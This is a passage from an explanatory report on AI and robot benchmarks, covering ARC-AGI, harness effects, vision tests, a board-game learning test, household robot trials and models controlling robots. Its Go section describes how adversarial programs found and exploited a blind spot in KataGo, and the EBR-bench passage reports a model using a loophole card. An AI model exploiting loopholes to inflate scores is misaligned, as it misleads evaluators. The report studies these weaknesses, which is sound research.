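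### Puzzles built to be easy for people

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the first of the best-known tests of this kind in 2019. Like Bach, he judges intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of small puzzles, each with its own rule. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after", followed by one more "before". The test taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing "after".

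In one type of puzzle, the "before" grids show green lines on a black background, some of which form closed loops. In the "after" grids, the space inside each loop is yellow and everything else is the same. Most people see at once that the rule is to fill in the loops, and they can apply it to new grids with loops of other shapes and sizes. The puzzle requires an idea of inside and outside but no knowledge of the world, and memorising the answers to other puzzles does not help.

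A puzzle takes people about thirty seconds on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private set, which Chollet kept back for scoring, got 97% and 98% and together solved every puzzle. Most people would do worse. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and colleagues (2024) tested a large sample of people on a public set, and the average participant solved 64%. "Easy for people" therefore means that some people can solve each puzzle without training, even though a typical person can't solve them all.

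In a 2020 contest, 913 teams wrote programs to solve the puzzles. The winning program solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations on the grids. Over the next four years, language models became much larger and better at most things but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, did much better. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

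ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its rules involve several steps, and a puzzle takes people about five minutes. Its makers tested more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them had solved. In May 2025 the released version of o3, at its medium setting, scored 53% on the first test and 3% on the second. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats any score under 5% as noise. But in February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% on the second test.

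Some of that recovery may have come from practice on similar puzzles. A company can ask a model to invent thousands of ARC-style puzzles, have it solve them, check the answers automatically and train it on the successful attempts. After millions of rounds, a new puzzle will often resemble ones the model has practised on. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives some evidence of such practice. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gave Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which colour each number stood for. In its working, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the code ARC uses. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. This doesn't show that it had seen the private puzzles, but it makes its score weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar ones.

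### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to find out by experimenting and then use what they learned on later levels, which combine the same ideas in harder ways. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player does.

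An in-house studio built the games and tested each one on ten members of the public in San Francisco, who received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they finished. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten completed all its levels on their first try. The median successful attempt took eight minutes. The 25 public games are easier and serve as a demonstration. The studio made the 110 private games different from the public ones to limit how much practising on similar games would help.

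The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people need $h$ actions to complete a level and the machine needs $a$, the machine scores

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating people. Taking twice as many actions as people earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1, the second 2 and so on, for a total of 15. A machine that completes the first level as efficiently as people, completes the second with twice as many actions and then gets stuck would score $(1 + 2 \times 0.25)/15$, or 10%.

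When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. If all the games had five levels, a machine that efficiently completed only the first level of each would have scored 6.7%. Most first levels were therefore either too hard for these models or took them far more actions than people needed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported similar scores for the next two models, 0.43% and 0.18%.

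The foundation contrasted machines that score below 1% with humans who "can solve 100%" of the games. The human figure counts games that at least two people in ten could solve, while the machine figure is a single machine's average score. OpenAI later estimated from the official records of play that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games, since many people did not finish and others wasted moves. The gap in March was still very large, but about half the size that the foundation's comparison suggested.

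### What the harness threw away

At first the foundation tested models with almost no harness, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of whoever wrote the software around it. A harness can greatly raise a model's score on one game and make no difference on another. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model write small programs to search the record of its own moves, and tried it on three of the public games. On a variant of another public game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On a third kind of game, it scored 0% either way.

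A minimal harness also affects scores. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The model reasons privately before each move, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after each move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

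OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and carries on from the summary. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings and recommends it in its article. But the company already used the settings in its ordinary products, so they were not special preparation for ARC-AGI-3.

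GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better under both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on 55 of the private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down, while the "provider adapter" preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

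| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model playing the same games, so Astra could read the grids, discover the rules and plan its moves. With the standard harness, it lost most of its points because it could not retain what it had worked out. Raising the reasoning effort recovered some of those points, presumably because Astra could reconstruct more of the lost information, but even at maximum effort it scored well below its result with the adapter and no extra effort.

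Oddly, the bottom two rows show that with the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. A model that does not reason in private may put more of its reasoning into its visible notes, which this harness keeps. In the last row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model set to no reasoning effort should have little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that preserving private reasoning isn't the only way the adapter helps. Compaction probably accounts for much of the gain, though ARC Prize did not report separate results for the two features.

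Memory was not the only obstacle for earlier models. With both settings turned on, Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Astra must also be better at working out what is going on. Its notes were unusually compact and used a shorthand it had invented. In one game, where a mechanism had to grow and shrink, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". When another harness allowed it to run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then a second to deal with the guards and a third to predict the patrols.

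A reader who wants one number for Astra has to decide which conditions are fair. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. The adapter is closer to the conditions for the human testers, who could remember their reasoning from one key press to the next. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) points out a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement that each score is the maximum at any level of effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the documentation did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its tests. Picking the best of the six rows makes little difference for the adapter, where the scores are all within about three points of one another, but for the standard harness the best score is more than three times the worst.

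With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among players who completed the level, so it excludes people who gave up. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that it was wrong. People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 a game, plus the $5 bonus for finishing it.

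ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, and it said before any model came close to a perfect score that even a perfect score would not prove it. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has matched human efficiency, measured in actions, on 55 games. Unlike running a restaurant or looking after a toddler, these games have fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, and each can be finished in one sitting.

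### Reading a clock and following a line

According to OpenAI's description of ARC-AGI-3, the model receives each picture as text, with one symbol per square, so a perfect score does not show that a model can see. Other tests check vision directly, using pictures that require little knowledge or reasoning.

Alek Safar's *ClockBench* (2025) consists of 180 drawings of analog clocks in 36 designs, some with Roman numerals, mirrored faces or other complications. People gave the right answer 89.1% of the time. The best of eleven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3%. This is much better than guessing, since a clock can show 720 different times to the minute, but far worse than most schoolchildren would do. Models that read a clock correctly usually also answered follow-up questions correctly, such as what the time would be some hours later. Reading the clock was harder for them than the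 arithmetic, as Moravec would have expected.

*BabyVision*, by Liang Chen and colleagues (2026), tests visual skills from earlier in childhood. Its 388 questions require the viewer to follow one line through a tangle, find the shape that differs slightly from its neighbours, or count blocks when some are hidden behind others. Adults scored 94.1%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in January 2026, scored 49.7%. On a shorter version that the researchers also gave to children, it did better than typical three-year-olds but worse than six-year-olds.

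Chen and colleagues suspect that the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and then reason about the description. This works for a photograph of a dog on a sofa but not for a tangle of lines, because no one would describe the exact path of each curve in words. If they are right, Polanyi's paradox still applies in a new form, even though these models learn from pictures as well as text.

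Machines have improved at reading clocks. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2026 put the best model at 50.1%, nearly four times the score from the previous September but still far below people. This score and the first BabyVision scores predate Astra and Fable 5.2, so they are evidence about the models of early 2026. Given what happened on ARC-AGI-3 between March and September, they are weak evidence that current models cannot follow a line.

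### Practice at a board game

A person who plays an unfamiliar board game ten times usually gets better at it. In 2026 Epoch AI tested whether language models do too, using Earthborne Rangers, a game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes missions. Epoch AI chose it because few people have written about it and it consists almost entirely of text on cards, so memorised advice and difficulty interpreting images should have little effect on the result. The test, called EBR-bench, covers the opening part of the game, which has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours.

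In Epoch AI's July report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), models played the same board game up to 30 times. They had the rules, could keep notes and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores stayed roughly flat. Newer models scored somewhat higher than older ones from the start, but did not learn any faster. An experienced human player had achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

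The report identifies two reasons for the low scores. First, the models lost cards too quickly. In Earthborne Rangers, an injury or setback removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A skilled player loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds out of a day, while random play loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the creatures attacking them. Second, the models experimented too little. Players build their own deck before starting, and the best deck may be worth twice as much as the worst, but the models tended to keep choosing the same kind. Even when Epoch AI gave them a player's written advice, they gained only two to three and a half objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped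 more.

Epoch AI then tested 15 people properly, recruiting them through its researchers' personal and professional networks. It paid them $30 an hour and let them play up to ten games on the same software the models used. Two dropped out early, and the best of the other 13 achieved all 21 objectives.

Scores jumped when Astra came out in September. Epoch AI reported in October that Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts, but only because one overpowered card let it skip much of the difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick, so using it was hardly cheating. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not the ability to spot a loophole. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the leading models scored higher on average than the median human participant and occasionally matched the best.

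A model can score well without learning, because it may be good at the game from the start. Epoch AI therefore runs each model twice, once with eight practice games before two that count, and once with only the two that count. The difference between the scores shows how much practice helped. In July, this difference was zero or negative for the models tested. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. More recently, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

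The "almost as much" depends on how Epoch AI measures human learning. A person cannot play for the first time twice, so Epoch AI compares a participant's last two games with their first two. The participants knew that their first games would not count and may have tried less hard in them, which would make human learning look larger than it was. Epoch AI read the records of play and saw no sign of lower effort.

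The harness also affects scores here. A model cannot hold all the text from ten long games at once, so it has to summarise as it plays, and Epoch AI can choose how much text builds up first. Summarising earlier raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Those changes equal two or three objectives out of 21, about as much as most models later gained from practice. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the test, concluded that it "may measure continual learning" but does not elicit the models' best performance. It recommended, among other things, making the models tidy their notes regularly. Epoch AI refused because keeping good notes is part of what it wants to test.

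Better-known card games show a similar change. In October, Chen (2026) reported in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that models that could barely win that computer game a few months earlier now won more than 90% of the time at its easiest setting, but at most 20% at its hardest.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

A capable model can get a low score with the wrong harness. A very high score can also hide a weakness, and the best example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The free Go program KataGo plays far better than any human professional. In 2022 a group of researchers set out to beat it without building a stronger player.

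Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program by having it play KataGo repeatedly and rewarding it for wins. KataGo did not learn during these games, so the attacker could keep looking for mistakes in the same opponent. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which made KataGo lose under the strict scoring rules used for computers. Go players objected that this was a technicality, since people would have judged KataGo to be winning.

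The second trick was harder to dismiss. The attacker let KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring, and lost dozens of stones at once. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though KataGo was playing at a level well above the best humans. KataGo lost less often when given much more time to compute its moves, but the attacker still won some games.

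The attacker was otherwise a poor player that human amateurs could beat. Yet it beat KataGo, which beats the best professionals, who in turn beat amateurs. A single scale of playing strength cannot represent this circle. It is a practical example of the theoretical point that the better player on average need not be better at everything.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then played KataGo without a computer's help during play. In February 2023 the Financial Times reported that he had won 14 games out of 15. His method would not have worked on a person of modest ability, who would have noticed the stones closing in around the ring. Nobody knows exactly why KataGo missed the threat. It had become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, and such rings were probably rare in those games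 because neither side gained by making one.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which worked against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, then trained new attackers against the updated program, and one of them won 91% of its games. As another defence, the researchers had KataGo and an attacker take turns learning to beat each other for several rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of its games. They also built a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the design of KataGo's network, and an attacker beat it 78% of the time. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

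Go programs have trained further since 2024, so these win rates may be out of date. Playing the old attackers against a newer program would not show whether it can still be beaten, because the repaired KataGo of 2023 would have passed that test too. Finding out requires training a new attacker and giving it a fair chance to succeed.

### How long a gap lasts

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months. The gap on EBR-bench had begun to close within three months, although nobody had set out to teach language models Earthborne Rangers. KataGo's weakness remained about a year and a half after its discovery, even though its developers had been trying to fix it. Anyone going by the first scores alone would have expected this weakness to be fixed soonest, since KataGo was the only one of these systems that was already superhuman.

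Part of the explanation may be that the tests work differently. ARC-AGI-3 and EBR-bench use games that stay the same while the models improve, but an attacker in Go adapts to whatever defence it meets. Astra scored 99.9% on games that a studio finished before Astra existed, but no one has shown how it would do if an opponent could design new ARC-AGI-3 games to defeat it.

The score also doesn't show how well Astra would do at tasks that require speed. The game in ARC-AGI-3 stands still between moves so that reflexes don't matter, and at its highest settings Astra had no time limit on its thinking before each key press.

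## Trials of robots trained for household tasks

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, household trials test seeing, deciding and moving together. A greasy pan, for example, moves around while the robot is cleaning it, so the robot has to keep adjusting. The robot has usually practised the chore, often with the same objects, so a high success rate does not mean it could do the chore in an unfamiliar kitchen.

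### How people train a household robot

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Benjie Holson describes the usual training method, learning from demonstration. An operator controls the robot remotely, either by moving a second copy of the robot, which the first one mirrors, or with a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers. The operator repeats a 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. At 20 seconds each, 500 recordings total less than three hours.

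A neural network then learns to imitate the operator. If $o_t$ is what the robot's sensors register at moment $t$, $a_t$ is the operator's command at that moment and $\pi$ is the robot policy, the simplest kind of training adjusts the policy to make

$$\sum_t \lVert \pi(o_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. In words, the policy's commands should be as close as possible to the operator's.

Developers rarely train the network from scratch. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot policies, starts with one of Google's open models that has already learned from pictures and text, according to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*. The company then trains this model on recordings of robots doing many different tasks, and finally on recordings of the chore it wants done. Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*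 that the pictures and text help the model recognise a teapot and connect it with water. The robot recordings teach it how to grip and lift.

A policy that only imitates its operators will not do better than they do. In September 2025, operators mostly could not feel forces at the robot's wrists, had no sense of touch and could do little with its fingers except open and close them. Holson estimated from videos that these robots were precise to within one to three centimetres. That is good enough for folding a towel, so he thought people were reading too much into videos of robots doing laundry. He looked for chores that these methods should not be able to handle.

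### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

Holson chose fifteen chores, filmed himself doing them and promised medals to the first robots that could do them too.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob | Push open a self-closing door with a lever handle | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever handle |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out |
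| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Unlock a door with a key |
| Fingertips | Roll up matching socks | Use a dog poop bag | Peel an orange by hand |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Wash peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

A robot had to do each chore by itself, filmed in one uncut video shown at normal speed, and could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. He thought a robot would need to sense force to spread peanut butter and wipe glass, and would need hands with many fingers to handle keys and socks. He expected robots to manage the hardest chores in a year to eighteen months, except for the dress shirt, which he thought would take three to ten years.

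IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through the round-knob door in 18 seconds. Sunday Robotics completed the sock-rolling task. On 22 December 2025 Physical Intelligence published videos of its robots doing most of the remaining tasks, using cameras and simple pincer grippers. Holson admitted he had been wrong about force sensing, fingers and waterproofing, in remarks reprinted in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*.

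Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 chores. That count seems to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Holson's rules forbid tools, and the company did not count it as a success. The company did not attempt the dress shirt because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve. In the key task, the robot picked up the key from a table. Holson had wanted someone to drop a keyring into the robot's hand and the robot to find the right key without putting the ring down, and he left that version of the challenge open.

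On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new recordings, and the sock task needed about eight. Physical Intelligence had not tried to maximize success rates, and has other training methods for improving reliability. Still, a robot with a 52% chance of success at each of five chores would complete all five less than 4% of the time.

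The robots were also slow. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key, two and a half times as long to make the sandwich and twenty times as long to fold the inside-out T-shirt. If the person is as quick as Holson was, the T-shirt time is well over his limit, but he did not list the T-shirt among the medals still to be won.

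Physical Intelligence mounts cameras on the robot's wrists, close to the fingers, so they could partly replace touch. They can show the gripper's rubber pads bending as it closes on an object, which may bend too. When the robot spreads peanut butter, they can show the knife flexing and squashing the bread. Harvey (2025) points out in *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* that the dog poop bag is harder because it covers the wrist cameras.

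This weakens Brooks's case that robots cannot learn dexterity without touch, but touch might still help. About half the attempts failed, and Physical Intelligence did not report results for the same robots with touch sensors. Figure's Helix 02 system uses touch sensors and cameras in the palms, and in early 2026 the company showed a robot carrying out 61 actions in a row over four minutes.

Physical Intelligence also took a standard model trained on pictures and text and trained it on the recordings of each chore, without the earlier training on other robot tasks. That model failed every chore and got 9% of the way through on average. A few hours of recordings were therefore enough for the company's own model only because it had already learned from many more. The company concludes that Moravec's paradox is really about missing data. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, since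 its business is collecting robot data and training on it, but the comparison supports the conclusion.

A Chinese company, Star Motion Era, later repeated three of the chores, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*. Its robot reportedly used a key in 49 seconds, turned a sock inside out in 64 seconds, and peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds. Physical Intelligence's robot had taken 2 minutes 46 seconds to peel an orange with a tool. These times are for successful attempts and don't measure how often the robots failed.

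### The harder list

In January 2026 Holson set fifteen new chores, which he describes in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch a thrown egg | Fry an egg and slide it onto a plate | Separate the yolk using the shell |
| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill | Hammer in a nail | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
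| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal and sort a poker hand |
| Whole body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

Several of these chores require speed. A robot could take its time with everything on the first list, but it has to keep up with an egg in the air. Some readers had complained that the robots were waving sponges around without getting things clean, so Holson now requires that no ketchup remain on the counter. His wife, who teaches preschool, suggested the granola bar because her pupils need help opening snacks. Holson thinks robots now have the dexterity of a three-year-old and the patience of a computer, and he allows them 46 minutes for the duvet cover.

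There is little public evidence so far of robots completing these chores. Humanoids struggled with hammering and other practical tasks at a robot competition in Beijing in August 2026, according to Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026). That suggests the hammer was a reasonable choice.

### Where the 88% failure rate comes from

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a much lower success rate than Physical Intelligence does. According to the report's summary, robots succeed in only 12% of "real household tasks", but the detailed chapter shows that this figure comes from a simulation.

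The simulation, BEHAVIOR-1K, is a set of 1,000 chores in virtual homes. Researchers at Stanford chose the chores by asking people what they wanted robots to do. A 2025 competition used 50 of them and provided 10,000 recordings of people steering the virtual robot, totaling more than 1,200 hours, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Past Events*. That is an average of about 24 hours per chore. The winning team completed 12.4% of its attempts. Its robot almost solved some chores but failed others in all ten trials, according to Robot Learning Collective's *winning behavior 1k challenge*. A robot that succeeds at a chore a quarter of the time would still fail ten trials in a row about one time in 18, so ten failures do not prove that the robot cannot do the chore.

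The winners had more recordings per chore than Physical Intelligence but succeeded much less often. One likely reason is that the chores are long. The recordings average seven minutes, and the robot has to search several rooms and handle many objects, so it has more chances to make a mistake. The competition also measures partial success with a Q-score, roughly the share of a chore's goals that the robot achieves, and the winners scored 0.26.

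Scores rose quickly over the following year. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a success rate of 41.4% and a Q-score of 0.619 in 500 attempts at the first 50 tasks in the 2026 competition. If its results hold up, the success rate has risen from 12.4% to 41.4%. The comparison isn't exact, because the new figure comes from the entrants' own tests on public versions of the tasks and the older one comes from private versions. But the 2025 winners found little difference between their public and private scores.

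The average conceals large differences between chores. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), by the team that came second in 2026, gives these success rates from three rounds of testing:

| Simulated chore | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Make microwave popcorn | 90% | 100% |
| Cook hot dogs | 80% | 90% |
| Reshelve library books | 70% | 80% |
| Put away toys | 40% | 50% |
| Chop an onion | 30% | 60% |
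| Tidy the living room | 0% | 30% |
| Chop wood | 0% | 10% |
| Make pizza | 0% | 0% |

The toy task shows how strict the success rate is. The robot achieved about 90% of the goals on average but finished the whole job at most half the time, presumably because it often left a toy or two on the floor. A parent might still be quite happy with that result. The pizza task shows how badly people judge difficulty. Someone involved in the original competition calls it "one of the easier tasks in our list" in Stanford HAI's article *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics*.

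Some of the progress in 2026 came from sources other than robot training. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes the ninth-placed entry, reports a success rate of 27.3% on 100 chores. The team handed part of the work to Astra because it did far better than their trained policy on 14 chores that were hard for the policy. On the 50 chores from 2025, the trained policy alone raised the team's Q-score from 0.26 to 0.371, despite having less time per attempt than the year before.

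All these scores come from a simulator, and a policy that handles a virtual glass well may drop a real one.

### Why a backflip can be easier than a glass of water

Robots at the Beijing competition were better at athletics than at chores. One humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record, according to Reuters' *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m* (2026). Yet robots at the same event had trouble with nails. People can safely assume that a human sprinter can also pick up a hammer. Scientific American quotes Brooks's warning, from an earlier race, that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has the same general competence as a person.

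A backflip looks harder than a sprint, but much of it happens where nothing touches the robot. If the robot leaves the floor at a speed $v$ and lands at the same height, it is in the air for

$$t = \frac{2v}{g}$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. At three metres per second, that is 0.61 seconds, so the robot has to rotate at about 1.6 turns a second to land on its feet. This takes powerful motors and good timing, but the motion is the same every time, so engineers can calculate it in advance.

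A robot on a staircase has to make contact with a new surface at every step. A foot that lands a few centimetres short may catch the edge, and each step starts from wherever the last one left the robot. Staircases also vary in height, depth, lighting and carpet. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be off by ten centimetres when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

The glass brings a further difficulty, because the robot has to grip it with a force that it cannot read off a picture. Suppose two fingers hold a glass of mass $m$ from either side, and the friction between finger and glass has a coefficient $\mu$. To keep the glass from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

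$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

Holding an empty, dry glass of 200 grams with a coefficient of friction of $\mu = 0.5$ takes about 2 newtons from each of two fingers. With 200 grams of water in the glass and a wet surface that lowers $\mu$ to 0.2, it takes almost 10. The robot has to grip about five times as hard, without breaking the glass, even though the glass looks the same. People tighten their grip when they feel the glass begin to slip.

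A mistake during a chore can also leave the robot with a new and harder chore. A robot that drops a glass faces a wet floor covered in broken glass, whereas after a failed backflip someone stands the robot up and it tries again from the same starting position. A policy that learned only from successful demonstrations has no example of what to do after a mistake, because its training minimised error only in situations the operators had been in. Operators can record recoveries too, but a chore can go wrong in many more ways than it can go right.

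For these reasons, a backflip can be easier for a robot than handling a glass, but this depends on the conditions. An engineer could make the glass task easy by always using the same plastic cup, half full and in the same place, while a backflip on a pile of laundry would be very hard.

### Another lock and another home

A robot's success at a task it has practised means more if the skill transfers to new situations. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lockbox and in a door, but the company did not show it opening any other locks. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, and they suspect that it had learned the position of those particular locks. We would not say that a person who could open only two locks knew how to use a key. The videos do show that a pincer gripper with cameras can make the necessary movements.

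The evidence is better for laundry and tidying. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had not seen before. An earlier model, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model trained in those same rooms, though it often failed on the first try. These trials tested the models with new homes and objects, but not with new types of chores. The company's trials also have not covered variations such as dried-on food or a nearly full dishwasher.

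The BEHAVIOR competition has the same limitation. Entrants train on recordings of the chores they will be tested on, so a score of 41.4% does not show how often a robot would succeed at a chore nobody had demonstrated.

Holson told Scientific American that a robot from one of these videos might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. Each step towards handling more variety seems to require about ten times as much data. If a chore requires nine hours of recordings in one setting, two such steps would require 900 hours, or more than a hundred eight-hour days. Even so, the results led him to cut his estimate for home robots from at least fifteen years to at least six.

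Videos of people doing chores may make household robots easier to train. Harvey describes research in which Physical Intelligence added such videos to its robot training. Performance roughly doubled in situations that only the human videos covered. The gain appeared once the model had trained on a wide enough variety of robot recordings.

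## Trials of language models controlling robots

The robots in the household trials had learned from recordings of people steering them through chores, whereas a language model learns mostly from text, pictures and computer code. If such a model could pick up a cup with an arm it had not been trained to use, its general ability would have carried over, at least partly, to controlling a robot. Several groups tested this in 2026. The models mostly failed in July, but by November the best model completed about two in five tasks in one trial with real robots.

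Engineers first used language models as planners. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. Its language model could break cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to make the arm pick up the rag. In 2023, Google researchers took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so that it produced gripper positions itself. The largest version could produce only one to three commands a second. Both systems relied on robot training for movement, and it was unclear whether a general model could control a robot without it.

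### Ways to connect a model to a robot

*Claude plays robotics*, a July 2026 study for Anthropic by Berman, Ilie and colleagues, compared four ways of turning a language model's output into robot movement.

| Arrangement | What the model does | What controls the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Chooses each motor force or hand movement | The model |
| Writing code | Writes a program that turns sensor readings into commands | The program |
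| Training a policy | Designs the rewards and practice for a new neural network | The new network |
| Steering a policy | Gives orders to a policy that someone has already trained, or corrects its moves | Mostly the trained policy |

Direct control is the hardest, partly because the models are slow. Berman and colleagues estimated that a legged robot needs about 83 decisions a second. Without any reasoning, the models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model chose its next command. Even with unlimited time to choose, the models could not do much.

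Having the model write code avoids the delay, because the program runs at full speed once written. This also suits models that already program well. Earlier in 2026, The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* described an agent that wrote robot programs from simple commands and matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. In June, Anthropic repeated an experiment in which teams of people had programmed a robot dog. Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times as fast as the fastest team at the tasks the people had completed. It still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely, and the experiment did not require it to work out how the dog's legs should move.

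### July 2026: poor control of arms and legs

For the arm trials, Berman and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. Each model tried every task from five starting positions. It received camera images and force readings from the gripper, but not the coordinates of the objects. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), and several models never succeeded. Newer models often reached the right object but then failed to grasp it or to put it in the right place.

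The models did worse with legged robots. No model got a simulated humanoid up from a collapsed position, whether it controlled the joints directly, wrote a program or trained a policy. Claude Opus 4.6 could balance a robot dog by setting its motor forces but could not make it stand up.

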